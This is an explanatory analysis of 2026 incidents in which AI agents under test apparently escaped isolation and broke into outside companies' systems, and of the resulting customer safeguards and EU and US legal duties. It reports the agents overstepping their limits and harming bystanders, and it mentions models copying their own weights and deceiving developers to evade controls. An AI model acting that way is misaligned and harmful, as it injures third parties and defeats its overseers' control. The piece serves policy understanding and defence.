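Customers can limit the permissions they give a vendor in their own systems, whatever the vendor says about its tests. Suppose a hospital with 4,000 mailboxes wants an AI assistant to handle email for 40 staff. If it grants access to only those 40 mailboxes, a stolen vendor credential would expose 1% of the hospital's mailboxes. If the assistant only summarises messages, read-only access would also stop an intruder from sending or deleting mail.

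The hospital can set the vendor's access to expire, log how the vendor uses it and set an alert for use from an unexpected address. It should also practise cutting off the access to learn how long this takes and which services stop working. It can reduce what could leak from the vendor by sending less data and agreeing a short retention period.

None of this stops an agent from attacking the hospital over the open internet, which could happen even if the hospital had never bought from an AI vendor. Ordinary security helps, because the agents in the 2026 incidents often relied on weak passwords and leaked credentials. Any organisation can search for its leaked credentials and require a second check at login.

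### The EU's code of practice

Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one way to comply. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, signatories of the voluntary code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

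The code counts AI models as possible insider threats, which CISA's definition does not. Signatories commit to running background checks on staff and contractors who might gain access to unreleased model weights, providing training in recognising insider threats, sandboxing models, and checking training data for tampering.

But the security commitment covers unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft of the model. It calls for sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights elsewhere, but an agent can break into a third party's database without moving its weights. A regulator would have a better argument under the code's rules on risk. Signatories must treat loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks as serious risks, and can continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. A hacking test with poor isolation might breach that requirement, though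 the vendor makes the initial judgement.

The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, including design and analysis. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours. The figures aren't fully comparable, because an evaluator can reuse scenarios it has already built. Still, a vendor that allows three days for everything would have trouble justifying the difference.

Customers see little of the resulting paperwork, because signatories give the Commission's AI Office a full report on each model but publish at most a summary, with sensitive material removed. They must update the full report if a serious incident or near miss undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable. A customer can ask whether the vendor has made such an update since they signed the contract.

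### The Commission's powers and its inquiries

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, its powers escalate, starting with requests for documents, and vendors can face a fine for an incomplete or misleading reply. The Commission can also demand evaluations of a model, restrict its sale and fine the vendor up to 3% of global revenue, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

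Another regulation took effect on 10 August. It covers how vendors must give access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The independent experts could obtain evidence that a vendor would not give a customer.

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć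 nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the safety requests went to about 10 companies and came with guidance on carrying out external evaluations.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against the two companies that month or possibly in January. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Act's duties in this area apply to companies that provide models, so the Commission would probably have to address an evaluator's mistakes through the vendor.

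### The research exemption

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market, as Apollo Research notes in its analysis of companies' internal models. Recital 25, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, shows that the exclusion includes testing aimed at a future product. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover the summer's incidents, which happened during tests.

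Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who reads the rules differently. The official said they don't apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading is awkward because isolation has to be in place before an escape. If the Act starts to apply only when a model gets out, it could require the vendor to report the escape but could hardly require the vendor to have prevented it.

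Bloomberg's sources suggest another approach, which is to treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would cover a vendor's preparations for a test, but it conflicts more directly with the wording of the exemption.

The law's explanatory notes contain support for both sides. Under Recital 115, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, companies should report serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use" and, where appropriate, protect the model throughout its lifecycle. Under Recital 97, the duties should always apply to the most capable models, but models used only for research before release are excluded. Courts can use such notes to interpret an EU law, but the notes can't override its articles.

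*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the exemption also has an exception for tests in real-world conditions. This exception fits poorly with the agents that attacked real companies, because their escapes were accidents and the Act's procedures are for planned trials with human participants and official approval.

The argument for exemption looks strongest on whether OpenAI had a duty to isolate its unreleased research model. It is weaker on reporting, and weaker still for any model already on the market at the time of the test. The Commission may also be unable to fine a company for conduct before 2 August, when its powers took effect. The incident at OpenAI on 20 September came after that date, but it seems to have done little harm.

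### US law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, including those from using models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

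The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, an incident generally has to involve a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The 2026 break-ins probably don't meet these thresholds.

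In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three federal proposals that would each set up a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The most relevant to bystanders is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three is law, so customers can't rely on these provisions yet.

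### Who has to tell a bystander

Under the EU code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office after learning that its model was involved. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI went public the day after it linked its agents to Hugging Face, so it first contacted the Commission well within five days. Anthropic published its account six days after finding its first three incidents, so it may or may not have met the deadline.

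The report has to identify the victim, but the code's reporting rules don't require anyone to tell them. Reports under SB 53 also go to officials, and the October practices from NIST and its partner agencies are voluntary. OpenAI took 30 days to tell the Australian government about the intrusion into its health portal, and even a prompt report to Brussels would not have guaranteed an earlier warning.

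Data protection law is more demanding, but it mostly puts the duty to report on the organisation that was holding the data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, that organisation generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify its regulator, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A company that hasn't noticed the intrusion can't do either. A vendor whose agent copied personal data might have duties of its own, but how the regulation applies to an accidental intrusion by an AI agent is unsettled.

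AI-specific rules therefore leave a gap that a contract could partly fill. A bank could require its vendor to notify the owner of any outside system that a test reaches, by the same deadline the vendor has for notifying the bank. The owner would usually have no right to enforce that promise, but the bank could.
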